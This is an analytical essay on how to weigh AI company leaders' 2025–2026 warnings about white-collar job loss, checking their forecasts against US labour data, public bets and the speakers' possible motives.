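# How to weigh AI companies' warnings about job loss and social upheaval

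## What AI company leaders have warned of, and how the warnings are read

Since 2025 the leaders of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said that their own products may put very large numbers of people out of work. The best-known warning is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Others have come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and from Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot and has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people take the warnings as honest notice from those well placed to give it, while others see them as advertising, because employers will want to buy a machine that can do the work of half of all junior office staff. The warnings became harder to judge in the spring of 2026, when some of the speakers took back or softened what they had said and others repeated it.

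AI developers are companies that train and sell advanced AI models, including Google and Meta. In this debate, a warning is a public statement by a developer's leader that the technology may cause serious social harm, chiefly mass job loss. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips the models run on, has persistently criticized these warnings.

### The warnings, January 2025 to February 2026

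In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his company would probably have an AI that could write code like a mid-level engineer within the year, and that such systems would eventually reduce the need for people to do that work. Zuckerberg was describing what his company expected to build, but when Amodei made a much larger forecast of the same kind four months later, he presented it as a warning.

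In an interview for *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, the junior office posts where careers in law, finance, consulting and technology begin. He said that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20 percent, and that all this could happen within one to five years. "Wipe out" is the columnists' paraphrase, although later accounts, such as that in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), put the whole sentence in quotation marks. Axios does quote him directly describing a possible future in which medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs".

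He addressed the warning to the US government and to the other AI companies, and said that both should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. The columnists added that leading executives elsewhere had told them of the same fear in private. They also noticed an irony: Amodei had spent that day on stage promoting what his systems could do. He acknowledged the contradiction, and he knew the usual reply to people in his position, which he gave as "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up." His answer was that sceptics should ask themselves what follows if the warning is right. He also floated a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each paid use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. (A token is the small unit of text by which developers charge.)

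The next day Amodei repeated the forecast on CNN. The network's report, which ABC17 News carried, noted that Anthropic was then selling a system that it said could work for nearly seven hours, about the length of a working day. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, which does not sell AI models, also said in 2025 that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. In November Amodei stood by his figures on *60 Minutes*, and the magazine *Reason* replied that very little evidence supported them.

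Amodei put the forecast in writing in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is a long essay on the dangers of AI, including job loss, biological terrorism, authoritarian governments armed with AI, and AI companies themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, which had an advance copy, printed the passage on jobs, in which Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years, and that AI more capable than everyone might arrive in only one or two. This is firmer than his May interview because "could" has become "will", but also weaker because "wipe out" has become "disrupt", and a disrupted job may still exist. In darker passages, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and wrote that it might leave behind a lasting underclass of people without work or on very low wages. He said he was trying "to jolt people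 awake", and he also asked people who write about AI risk to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the subject in a quasi-religious way.

In February Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. The quotation is as reported in *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder.

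Suleyman spoke of tasks, and a job consists of many tasks, some of which may remain when a machine takes over the rest. Coverage soon lost this distinction. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), a report in the business magazine *Fortune*, ran under a headline about "all white-collar work". By May the same magazine reported that Suleyman had predicted Amodei's job losses would come true in 18 months, which he had not said. Judging one of these warnings therefore requires reading the speaker's own words first.

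### Reversals and restatements, May to December 2026

The tone changed in May 2026. On 5 May, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and drew on an idea from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons had noticed that as steam engines burned coal more efficiently, Britain used more coal in total, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports how Amodei applied this to work. If AI does 90 percent of a job, people move to the remaining 10 percent, that part grows to fill their day, and each of them produces about ten times as much. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that an economy under that much strain might still suffer a "big disruption".

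Three weeks later two leaders gave opposite messages within about a day of each other. On 25 May Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how AI models work internally, spoke at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) about AI. Olah (2026) said in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* that there is "a real possibility" that AI will push people out of work "at very large scale". He said that supporting the people displaced would then be a moral imperative of historic proportions, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with poor countries.

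On 26 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a bank's conference in Sydney by video that he was "delighted to be wrong" about job losses. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now", and said his "intuitions were just off". His 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, praised the prosperity that new technology brings, but by mid-2025 he was warning that large numbers of jobs would disappear completely, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

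Altman's remarks fell somewhat short of the full recantation that headlines reported. *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, shows that he admitted being wrong about timing and economics but thought he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that "some of the companies in our space advocate". The Axios column *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* gives that remark context by setting his words against Olah's and describing the AI chiefs as split into camps. But when Altman defended his earlier warnings as talk about a real risk, he added "it still may". OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

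In June, Suleyman said on a podcast that he had expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks and had not meant that it would replace their roles, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026). That explanation fits the word "tasks" in his February statement, but fits "fully automated" much less well.

Mousicos and 华尔街见闻 both count Amodei among the leaders who had backed away from their warnings, but his statements in June make that hard to accept. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wrote that he had warned of job displacement to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt. He added that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. Yet he still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite every effort, and thought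 this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", since AI imitates human thinking so broadly. He asked governments for better statistics on AI and employment, wage insurance (payments to people who have to take a lower-paid job) and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If the losses proved large and permanent, he wanted long-term income support, possibly funded by taxes on the relevant companies.

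That month he also responded on Bloomberg to the charge of "doom marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming", and reports him saying that his level of concern had not changed. On ABC News he repeated his original numbers: half of entry-level office jobs, and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent.

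Two other leaders at his own company have sounded much less alarmed than he has. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had so far caused no material rise in US unemployment, and that he did not expect it to do so within the next year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, adds that McCrory did see weaker hiring of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg that replacing workers was a "tiny, tiny, tiny fraction" of what AI was doing in 2025 and 2026, mostly in customer support overseas. Asked in effect whether this might change, she answered "Absolutely", according to CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI job displacement*. Neither of them contradicts a forecast that runs to 2030.

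Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the idea that AI will destroy half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused the executives who say such things of having a "God complex". He argues that they confuse jobs with tasks. According to *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, he told company founders in the summer of 2026 that a job has a purpose, which people serve by carrying out many tasks. When a machine takes over some of those tasks, he said, the judgment, coordination and responsibility remain, and a hospital or software firm with a long backlog may take on more work and hire more people. He gave radiologists and software engineers as examples of professions that had grown while AI took over part of their work, but granted that some occupations would vanish. 凤凰网 points out that his argument depends on employers using the time saved to expand. If demand is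 fixed, or if they prefer to cut costs, jobs are still lost. Amodei replied on Bloomberg that *The Adolescence of Technology* has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, criticized the speakers more than the forecast. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said in May, advising people to listen to economists instead. He called the warnings "extremely destructive" because, he said, some high-school students have read them and become depressed. He told students to go to college regardless, according to Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*. Satya Nadella, Suleyman's boss at Microsoft, takes a milder view than Suleyman and expects new and more demanding tasks to appear as AI takes over existing ones.

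Amodei's and Altman's public messages kept diverging through the autumn. In September Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He said an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong with the models (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026), which is a separate worry from employment. He also told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Altman, by contrast, told young people about to enter the workforce that this was a great time to try something new (Moore, *I think this is a great time to go do the new*, 2026).

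On 25 November, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that Amodei was again warning of growing job losses among entry-level office workers within five years. In early December, according to *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes), he said that the risk to jobs might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

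### Two ways of hearing the same words

On the sincere reading, the speakers believe their forecasts and make them so that others can prepare. They are alarmed earlier than everyone else because they see new systems before the public does and know how quickly the systems have improved. Amodei told Axios that the makers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that workers are already a little better off if someone has managed to warn them. On this view, it is awkward but unsurprising for a company head to warn about the effects of his own product, and he asks for policies because he is worried about those effects.

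On the marketing reading, leaders give warnings because doing so helps them sell products, raise money or win influence. To an employer, a warning that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts is a description of the product. To an investor, a warning that it will do half of all such work is an estimate of the market. A legislator who hears that the matter is urgent may ask the speaker for advice on the rules. LeCun made the point about selling products when he said that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". On this reading, leaders would give the warnings whether or not they believed them, because the warnings are useful, so they need not be lying.

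Three ideas from economics and everyday reasoning help decide between the readings. A man selling a used car might say that it has never given him any trouble. The buyer learns nothing from this, because the man would say it whether the car was good or bad. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be true, and the car may be excellent.

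Now suppose that the seller of another car offers to pay for every repair during the first year. The promise would cost him little if the car is sound but a great deal if it is a wreck, so the owner of a wreck would probably not make it. The offer is a *costly signal*, an act or statement that gives listeners evidence because it would hurt an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. That difference matters more than the total expense. An expensive advertisement gives the buyer no information about the car if the owner of a wreck could afford it just as easily.

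A *statement against interest* is persuasive because the speaker seems to lose by making it. When a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes will last another year, he gives up a sale, and most people believe him because they see no reason for him to say it if it were false. Amodei appealed to the same instinct when he remarked that the token tax was "not in my economic interest". But this reasoning is only as strong as the speaker's loss is real. The customer may be so impressed that she brings the mechanic every repair for the next ten years, in which case his honesty was also good business. Similarly, a warning that sounds damaging to an AI company may do it no harm or even help it, so the fact that it sounds damaging is little reason to believe it.

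### Belief and truth

Proving a speaker's motives would not settle whether the forecast is true. Evidence of whether he believes it lies in what he gives up, what he says in private and whether his conduct matches his words. The forecast itself can be checked against hiring, wages and what AI systems can do. People often judge the forecast by the speaker's sincerity instead. Some decide that a warning is advertising and conclude that the jobs are safe, while others decide that the speaker is honest and start planning for 20 percent unemployment.

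Altman's case shows that a warning can be sincere without being accurate. If his account in Sydney is honest, he expected heavy losses among entry-level jobs by 2026, and he was wrong. It is just as possible for an insincere warning to be correct. A burglar alarm salesman may tell every household that thieves are working the street without knowing whether they are, and on some streets he will be right.

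Sincerity is some evidence that a claim is true, because a speaker who believes what he says may also know something his listeners don't. By Altman's own account, OpenAI's leaders have forecast the technology well and its social and economic effects badly. That suggests giving more weight to their beliefs about next year's models than to their beliefs about next year's labour market, since running an AI company gives them no special insight into the latter. McCrory and Dario Amodei work for the same company and have the same usage data, and they could both be sincere even though they expect quite different things in the near future.

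A leader may also sincerely believe the forecast partly because it suits the company. Olah told his Vatican audience that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and that these influence even people who sincerely mean well.

Finally, a warning differs from an ordinary prediction because the person giving it may hope to be wrong. If governments and employers take Amodei seriously and keep unemployment low by spending money to keep people in work, his forecast will look wrong. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore count against the forecast only to the extent that people had not acted on it.

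## Stating the prediction exactly and checking it against the record

The leaders of AI companies have seldom made it easy to tell exactly what their warnings predict. A forecast that people can check has four parts: how much will change, for whom, by when, and how sure the speaker is. A claim with none of these, such as "AI will transform office work," cannot be proven wrong. Amodei's forecast of May 2025 has all four, unlike most of the others, but each needs to be defined more precisely before anyone can check it against data.

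### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

The interview with Axios contains two figures, the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and an unemployment rate of 10 to 20 percent. "Half" might mean half the number of such jobs in 2025 or half the number there would have been in 2030 without AI. If the number would otherwise have grown, the second reading requires a smaller drop from the 2025 level. According to the column, employers would first stop opening new posts, then stop filling vacancies, and only later replace current employees with software. There would be no layoffs until that last stage, so anyone checking the forecast should look at hiring first.

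The population is hard to measure because no official statistic covers "entry-level white-collar jobs". Researchers use stand-ins, usually workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations whose tasks a language model could do. This is reasonable but imprecise, since it misses people such as a 40-year-old who retrains as a paralegal and starts in an entry-level job.

Under the official US definition, people generally count as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). This excludes a graduate who gives up looking for work and returns to university, and one who wanted to be an analyst but works in a bar. In October 2026, another 6 million Americans wanted a job but were not looking or could not start. So the part of the forecast about office jobs could come true while unemployment stayed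 low.

In October the US labour force was 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed. At 10 percent unemployment about 17 million would be out of work, 10 million more than now, and at 20 percent it would be 34 million, or 27 million more. If all the extra unemployed had lost entry-level office jobs, and these were half of all such jobs, the country would need to have 20 million of them to reach 10 percent and 54 million to reach 20 percent. But 54 million is a third of everyone who works in the United States, far too many to be in entry-level office jobs. Reaching 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range, would therefore require losses well outside the group he named, either because AI replaces senior workers too or because people who lose their salaries stop spending and shops and restaurants then lay off staff. Even 10 percent would require that almost nobody who loses an office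 job finds another kind of work.

The prediction's window of one to five years from May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it has been open for about seven months. The Axios columnists expected the change to come "gradually and then suddenly". A forecast of that shape can look wrong until shortly before it comes true, so a calm labour market in the window's first year is weak evidence against it. That shape also means the forecaster can't be clearly shown wrong for several years.

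That leaves "could", which is compatible with any chance above zero. In June 2026 Amodei spoke of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, which one listener may take as 20 percent and another as 60. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes him saying more firmly that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. But that bet is on a much weaker claim than the forecast, because he would win it if AI eliminated a hundred jobs and created ninety-nine.

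Amodei has also changed the wording of his prediction, and so have people repeating it. The most distorted version is in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of a talk-show interview with one of Amodei's critics. It is unclear whether the errors came from the critic or the summary.

| Telling | What happens to half the jobs | Which jobs | Latest date a reader would infer |
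|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out" them | entry-level white-collar | May 2030 |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | AI "will disrupt" them | entry-level white-collar | January 2031 |
| TBPN Digest, February 2026 | they "will be destroyed" | all jobs | about February 2028 |
| Tawil, April 2026 | AI "could displace" them | entry-level white-collar | April 2031 |

TBPN Digest's version of Amodei's prediction would put more than 80 million Americans out of work within about two years. He never predicted that, so refuting it doesn't show that his prediction is wrong.

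The dates in a forecast matter as much as the verbs. If a speaker says "within five years" every year, the deadline never arrives, and in November 2026 Amodei again spoke of job losses within five years. It seems fair to hold him to May 2030 for the figures he gave in 2025, and to treat any later prediction as a new forecast with its own deadline.

### Suleyman's 18 months

Suleyman's forecast of February 2026 has a much earlier deadline, August 2027, and he did not hedge it, saying "will". It also clearly covers the computer work of lawyers, accountants and the other office staff he listed. But it is unclear what to measure, because he said both that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, which depends on what the systems can do, and that most of the tasks would be "fully automated", which also depends on how employers use them.

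Evidence of what the systems can do supports his prediction fairly well. Tawil describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours each, and professionals also graded the answers. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the tasks are more neatly defined than a lawyer's real work. Still, the result makes human-level performance on most such tasks by August 2027 look quite possible.

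Full automation would require more than widespread use of AI. Tawil points out that employers would still need people to set the direction and check the results, especially in law, medicine and finance, where mistakes are expensive. In August 2027 one could ask a few thousand accountants to list the computer tasks they handled in a week and mark those that AI completed without them. If less than half of the tasks were marked, Suleyman was wrong, even if every accountant in the sample used AI all day. The unemployment rate would not settle the question, because he did not predict unemployment. In June he explained that he had expected AI to help people with their tasks, but that is a different and much safer forecast, and it cannot replace the one he made in February.

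### What Altman took back

Altman's retraction is hard to assess for the opposite reason, because he had never published the forecast he withdrew. He did not say in Sydney how many entry-level office jobs he had expected to be gone by May 2026, and his earlier public warning had no date. Listeners therefore had to take his word for both the forecast and how far off it was.

For the same reason his retraction is poor evidence against Amodei. Altman's deadline had arrived, and Amodei's window was only just opening.

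### Bets as a way of pinning down the words

People who bet on a forecast have to specify all four parts, or nobody will know who has won. In February 2026 Fredrik deBoer, a writer sceptical about AI, offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to change a great deal quickly. precariatmusings, in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, gives the stake as $5,000. The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, reprints deBoer's explanation that he chose the economy because economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while vaguer terms such as artificial general intelligence let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

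For deBoer to win, every condition on a list must hold on 14 February 2029. On the forum LessWrong, zeshen copied out several of them. Unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, and at least 68 percent of people aged 25 to 54 must be working or looking for work. Inflation-adjusted output must be no more than 30 percent below or 35 percent above its February 2026 level, and productivity must not have grown by more than 8 percent in any one year. No single occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half its jobs. precariatmusings quotes another condition, that employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35 percent.

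The limits are very wide, but deBoer loses if he misses any of them. zeshen expected him to be right about everything except the occupational categories, some of which are so small that one might easily halve. The play-money prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* on Manifold stood at 61 percent in February 2026. Some of the remaining 39 percent is the chance that one small occupation collapses, so it should not be read as the chance of mass unemployment.

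Alexander proposed ten years instead, according to TBPN Digest, and the two had not agreed on terms by mid-February. DeBoer saw this as the familiar tactic of making an extravagant claim, then retreating to a modest one when someone offers money. That is a fair criticism of the public argument, but Alexander does not run an AI company, and his reluctance is not evidence of what Amodei believes.

The bet's terms do not fit Amodei's forecast very well either. If unemployment were 15 percent in February 2029, Amodei would have been right, but deBoer would still win that part of the bet. The bet also ends 15 months before Amodei's window closes.

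A smaller bet, which both sides did accept, is more relevant. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) records a bet on average US unemployment in 2027, which Vasco Grilo and David Manheim agreed on 19 May 2025, shortly before Amodei's interview appeared. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.) If the average is above 8 percent, Grilo gives $2,000 to an organisation that Manheim chooses. If not, Manheim gives $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. Manheim risks one dollar for every two he could direct, so on the money alone the bet makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of unemployment above 8 percent at more than one in three, whereas a warning that something "could" happen gives no such probability.

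### The US labour market at the end of 2026

Unemployment is far below 8 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate was 4.0 percent in November, after hovering between 4.1 and 4.3 percent for most of the year. Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, although analysts had expected a gain of 90,000. But monthly figures are noisy, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a change in payrolls statistically significant only if it exceeds about 122,000.

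The rate fell partly because people stopped looking for work, and the definition doesn't count them as unemployed. The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. Some of those people retired or left the country, but even counting all of them as unemployed would bring the rate only to about 4.6 percent. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6 percent in October, though that figure leaves out most new graduates, the people the warnings are chiefly about. Professional and business services, the sector that includes law, accounting and consulting firms, has added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

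Economists disagree about how healthy this job market is. Rainey quotes one who called the November report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and another, Heather Long, who described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" state. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with high interest rates and inflation, and does not cite AI as a cause.

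The early stages of the Axios scenario would also look like low hiring with few layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US looked for this pattern. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

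The size of the gap depends on the trend line. If growth in office employment was going to slow anyway, some of the missing jobs would never have existed, and the count starts in April 2023, just after companies had finished hiring very freely. Even at face value, 1.5 million people are less than 1 percent of the labour force, well short of the 10 million that Amodei's lower figure requires.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

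The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, roughly how far a language model could speed up the work, and compared how employment in each group had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

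The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022 there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the researchers report a gap of 19 percent. Almost half of that gap is growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

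Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. The researchers distinguished these uses with records of how people use Claude from Anthropic, whose chief executive made the forecast. The job counts did not come from Anthropic, and the main pattern also appears with other measures of exposure to AI.

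The gap has been growing, though more slowly than a reader of the headlines would think. The same team reported 13 percent in August 2025, then 16 percent and now 19, but it calculated the earlier figures differently, adjusting for changes at each firm. By the current method, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, a little over a third of a percentage point a month. Fortune (2026) put the pace at about half a point.

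If the gap kept widening by a third of a point a month, it would reach about 36 percent in May 2030. At half a point a month, it would reach a little over 40 percent. Even if AI caused the whole gap, both figures would fall short of the half that Amodei forecasts. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors make no prediction of their own, and this extrapolation is crude, since better models could quicken the pace and an economy that adapts could slow it. But it does show that Amodei is forecasting an acceleration, not a continuation of the current pace.

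### The economists who doubt that AI is the cause

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

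A second team studied the question with other data, including the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the change in young people's employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. In the household survey, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell roughly 12 to 13 percent relative to the other groups, but the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed. The survey therefore does not show a decline that fits a literal reading of "wipe out."

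*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises a further objection, about timing. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concede that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged around the pandemic. They answer that the exposed occupations had returned to about their old relative position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a correction.

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has a simpler explanation for most of it. In Platformer's interview *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she says that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2022, and that the labour market peaked about three months later and has weakened since. When many people apply for each post, employers can ask for more experience, and applicants with no experience lose out. She says labour-market weakness "would explain almost everything going on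 with young people". She thinks AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but she warns against taking employers at their word when they blame layoffs on AI, because shareholders like to hear that explanation.

Her account fits the timing well, but it doesn't easily explain the Stanford gap, which is between young people in exposed jobs and young people in other jobs. A weak market should hurt young applicants in every kind of work. The gap also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. She could reply that employers in technology and other exposed industries depend more on borrowed or invested money, but the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for exposure to interest rates and left out technology firms. I think AI has probably played some part in the gap, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

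Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report on Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect if Edwards's explanation is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly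 of juniors.

None of these studies found anything like the losses in Amodei's forecast, and Anthropic's own head of economics agrees that the effect on unemployment has so far been immaterial. Most of them do find that the first jobs to go are in entry-level office work, as he predicted.

### The leaders' record as forecasters

Company leaders have a good recent record on a related question, how fast AI would improve. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent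 by September.

Anyone who dismissed everything AI executives said about the next year's models as hype would therefore have predicted poorly. It is less clear whether to believe the same executives about jobs, because a forecast of mass unemployment depends on more than the technology. Tawil breaks the argument into three premises: AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones.

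Access to unreleased models helps executives judge the first premise. They also know something about adoption because they can see their own sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. But executives can't tell from sales whether a customer used the software to replace staff or to take on more work. They know no more than anyone else about new jobs, because those jobs will mostly appear in businesses unconnected to their own.

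Knowing a technology well can mislead people about its effect on work. DeBoer recalled in an interview that when he was at high school in 1998, an eminent geneticist told his class that doctors would be out of work within a decade because of the Human Genome Project. The project succeeded, but patients still need doctors.

Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong, which happens much sooner with predictions about AI's abilities than with predictions about jobs. People learn within months whether a model can pass a mathematics test. But Edwards says that even now there are few reliable estimates of how many jobs computers destroyed and created. If unemployment reaches 10 percent by May 2030, economists will probably still be arguing about how much of it was due to AI.

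## Listing the possible motives and what each one predicts

Nobody can settle Suleyman's forecast before August 2027, or Amodei's before May 2030. In the meantime, people judge the forecasts by guessing why the speakers made them. A determined critic or admirer can fit almost any motive to almost any statement, so a proposed motive is useful only if it predicts something observable that the other motives don't. The best evidence is whom the speaker addresses, when he speaks, what he asks governments to do, and which companies' leaders warn while others keep quiet.

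### Seven motives

The table shows what to expect if each motive acted alone, but a person can have several at once. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to benefit itself.

| Motive | Audience | Timing | Policies asked for | Firms that warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | workers, voters, lawmakers | when the speaker learns something new | help for workers, even at the company's expense | any firm whose leader is worried |
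| Selling to employers | executives who buy software | around product launches | nothing that slows adoption | firms that sell AI to businesses |
| Impressing investors | the financial press | before the company raises money | nothing that cuts revenue | firms that need outside money |
| Regulatory capture | lawmakers and officials | while a bill is pending | costly rules that small rivals cannot afford | the largest developers |
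| Protecting reputation | the widest public, on the record | early, then again as harm appears | government action, which shifts the blame | firms that expect blame |
| Attracting staff | researchers and engineers | steadily, whatever the news | safety rules that staff favour | firms that compete for worried researchers |
| Distracting from present harms | journalists and regulators | after lawsuits or bad publicity | rules for distant dangers | firms with complaints against them |

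Alex Hanna, a sociologist who co-wrote *The AI Con*, described the sales pitch on KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco. Managers hear that competitors will leave their company behind, and workers hear that everyone else will work faster. Suleyman's forecast fits this pitch well. He gave it to the *Financial Times*, which executives read, and he named lawyers, accountants and marketing staff, who do the kind of work Microsoft sells Copilot for.

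Amodei's choice of audience fits the sales motive less well. Lichtenberg reported that he spoke in New York on 5 May 2026 at Anthropic's own briefing on financial services, so he was talking to customers and likely customers. If he used the forecast to sell software, this was the place to repeat it, but he gave the gentle version, in which workers get far more done. He has mostly given the harsh version to Axios, to television audiences and in essays for policymakers. This counts only mildly against the sales motive, because a bank that wants its staff to use Claude may prefer the gentle version, and its managers have already read the harsh one in the news.

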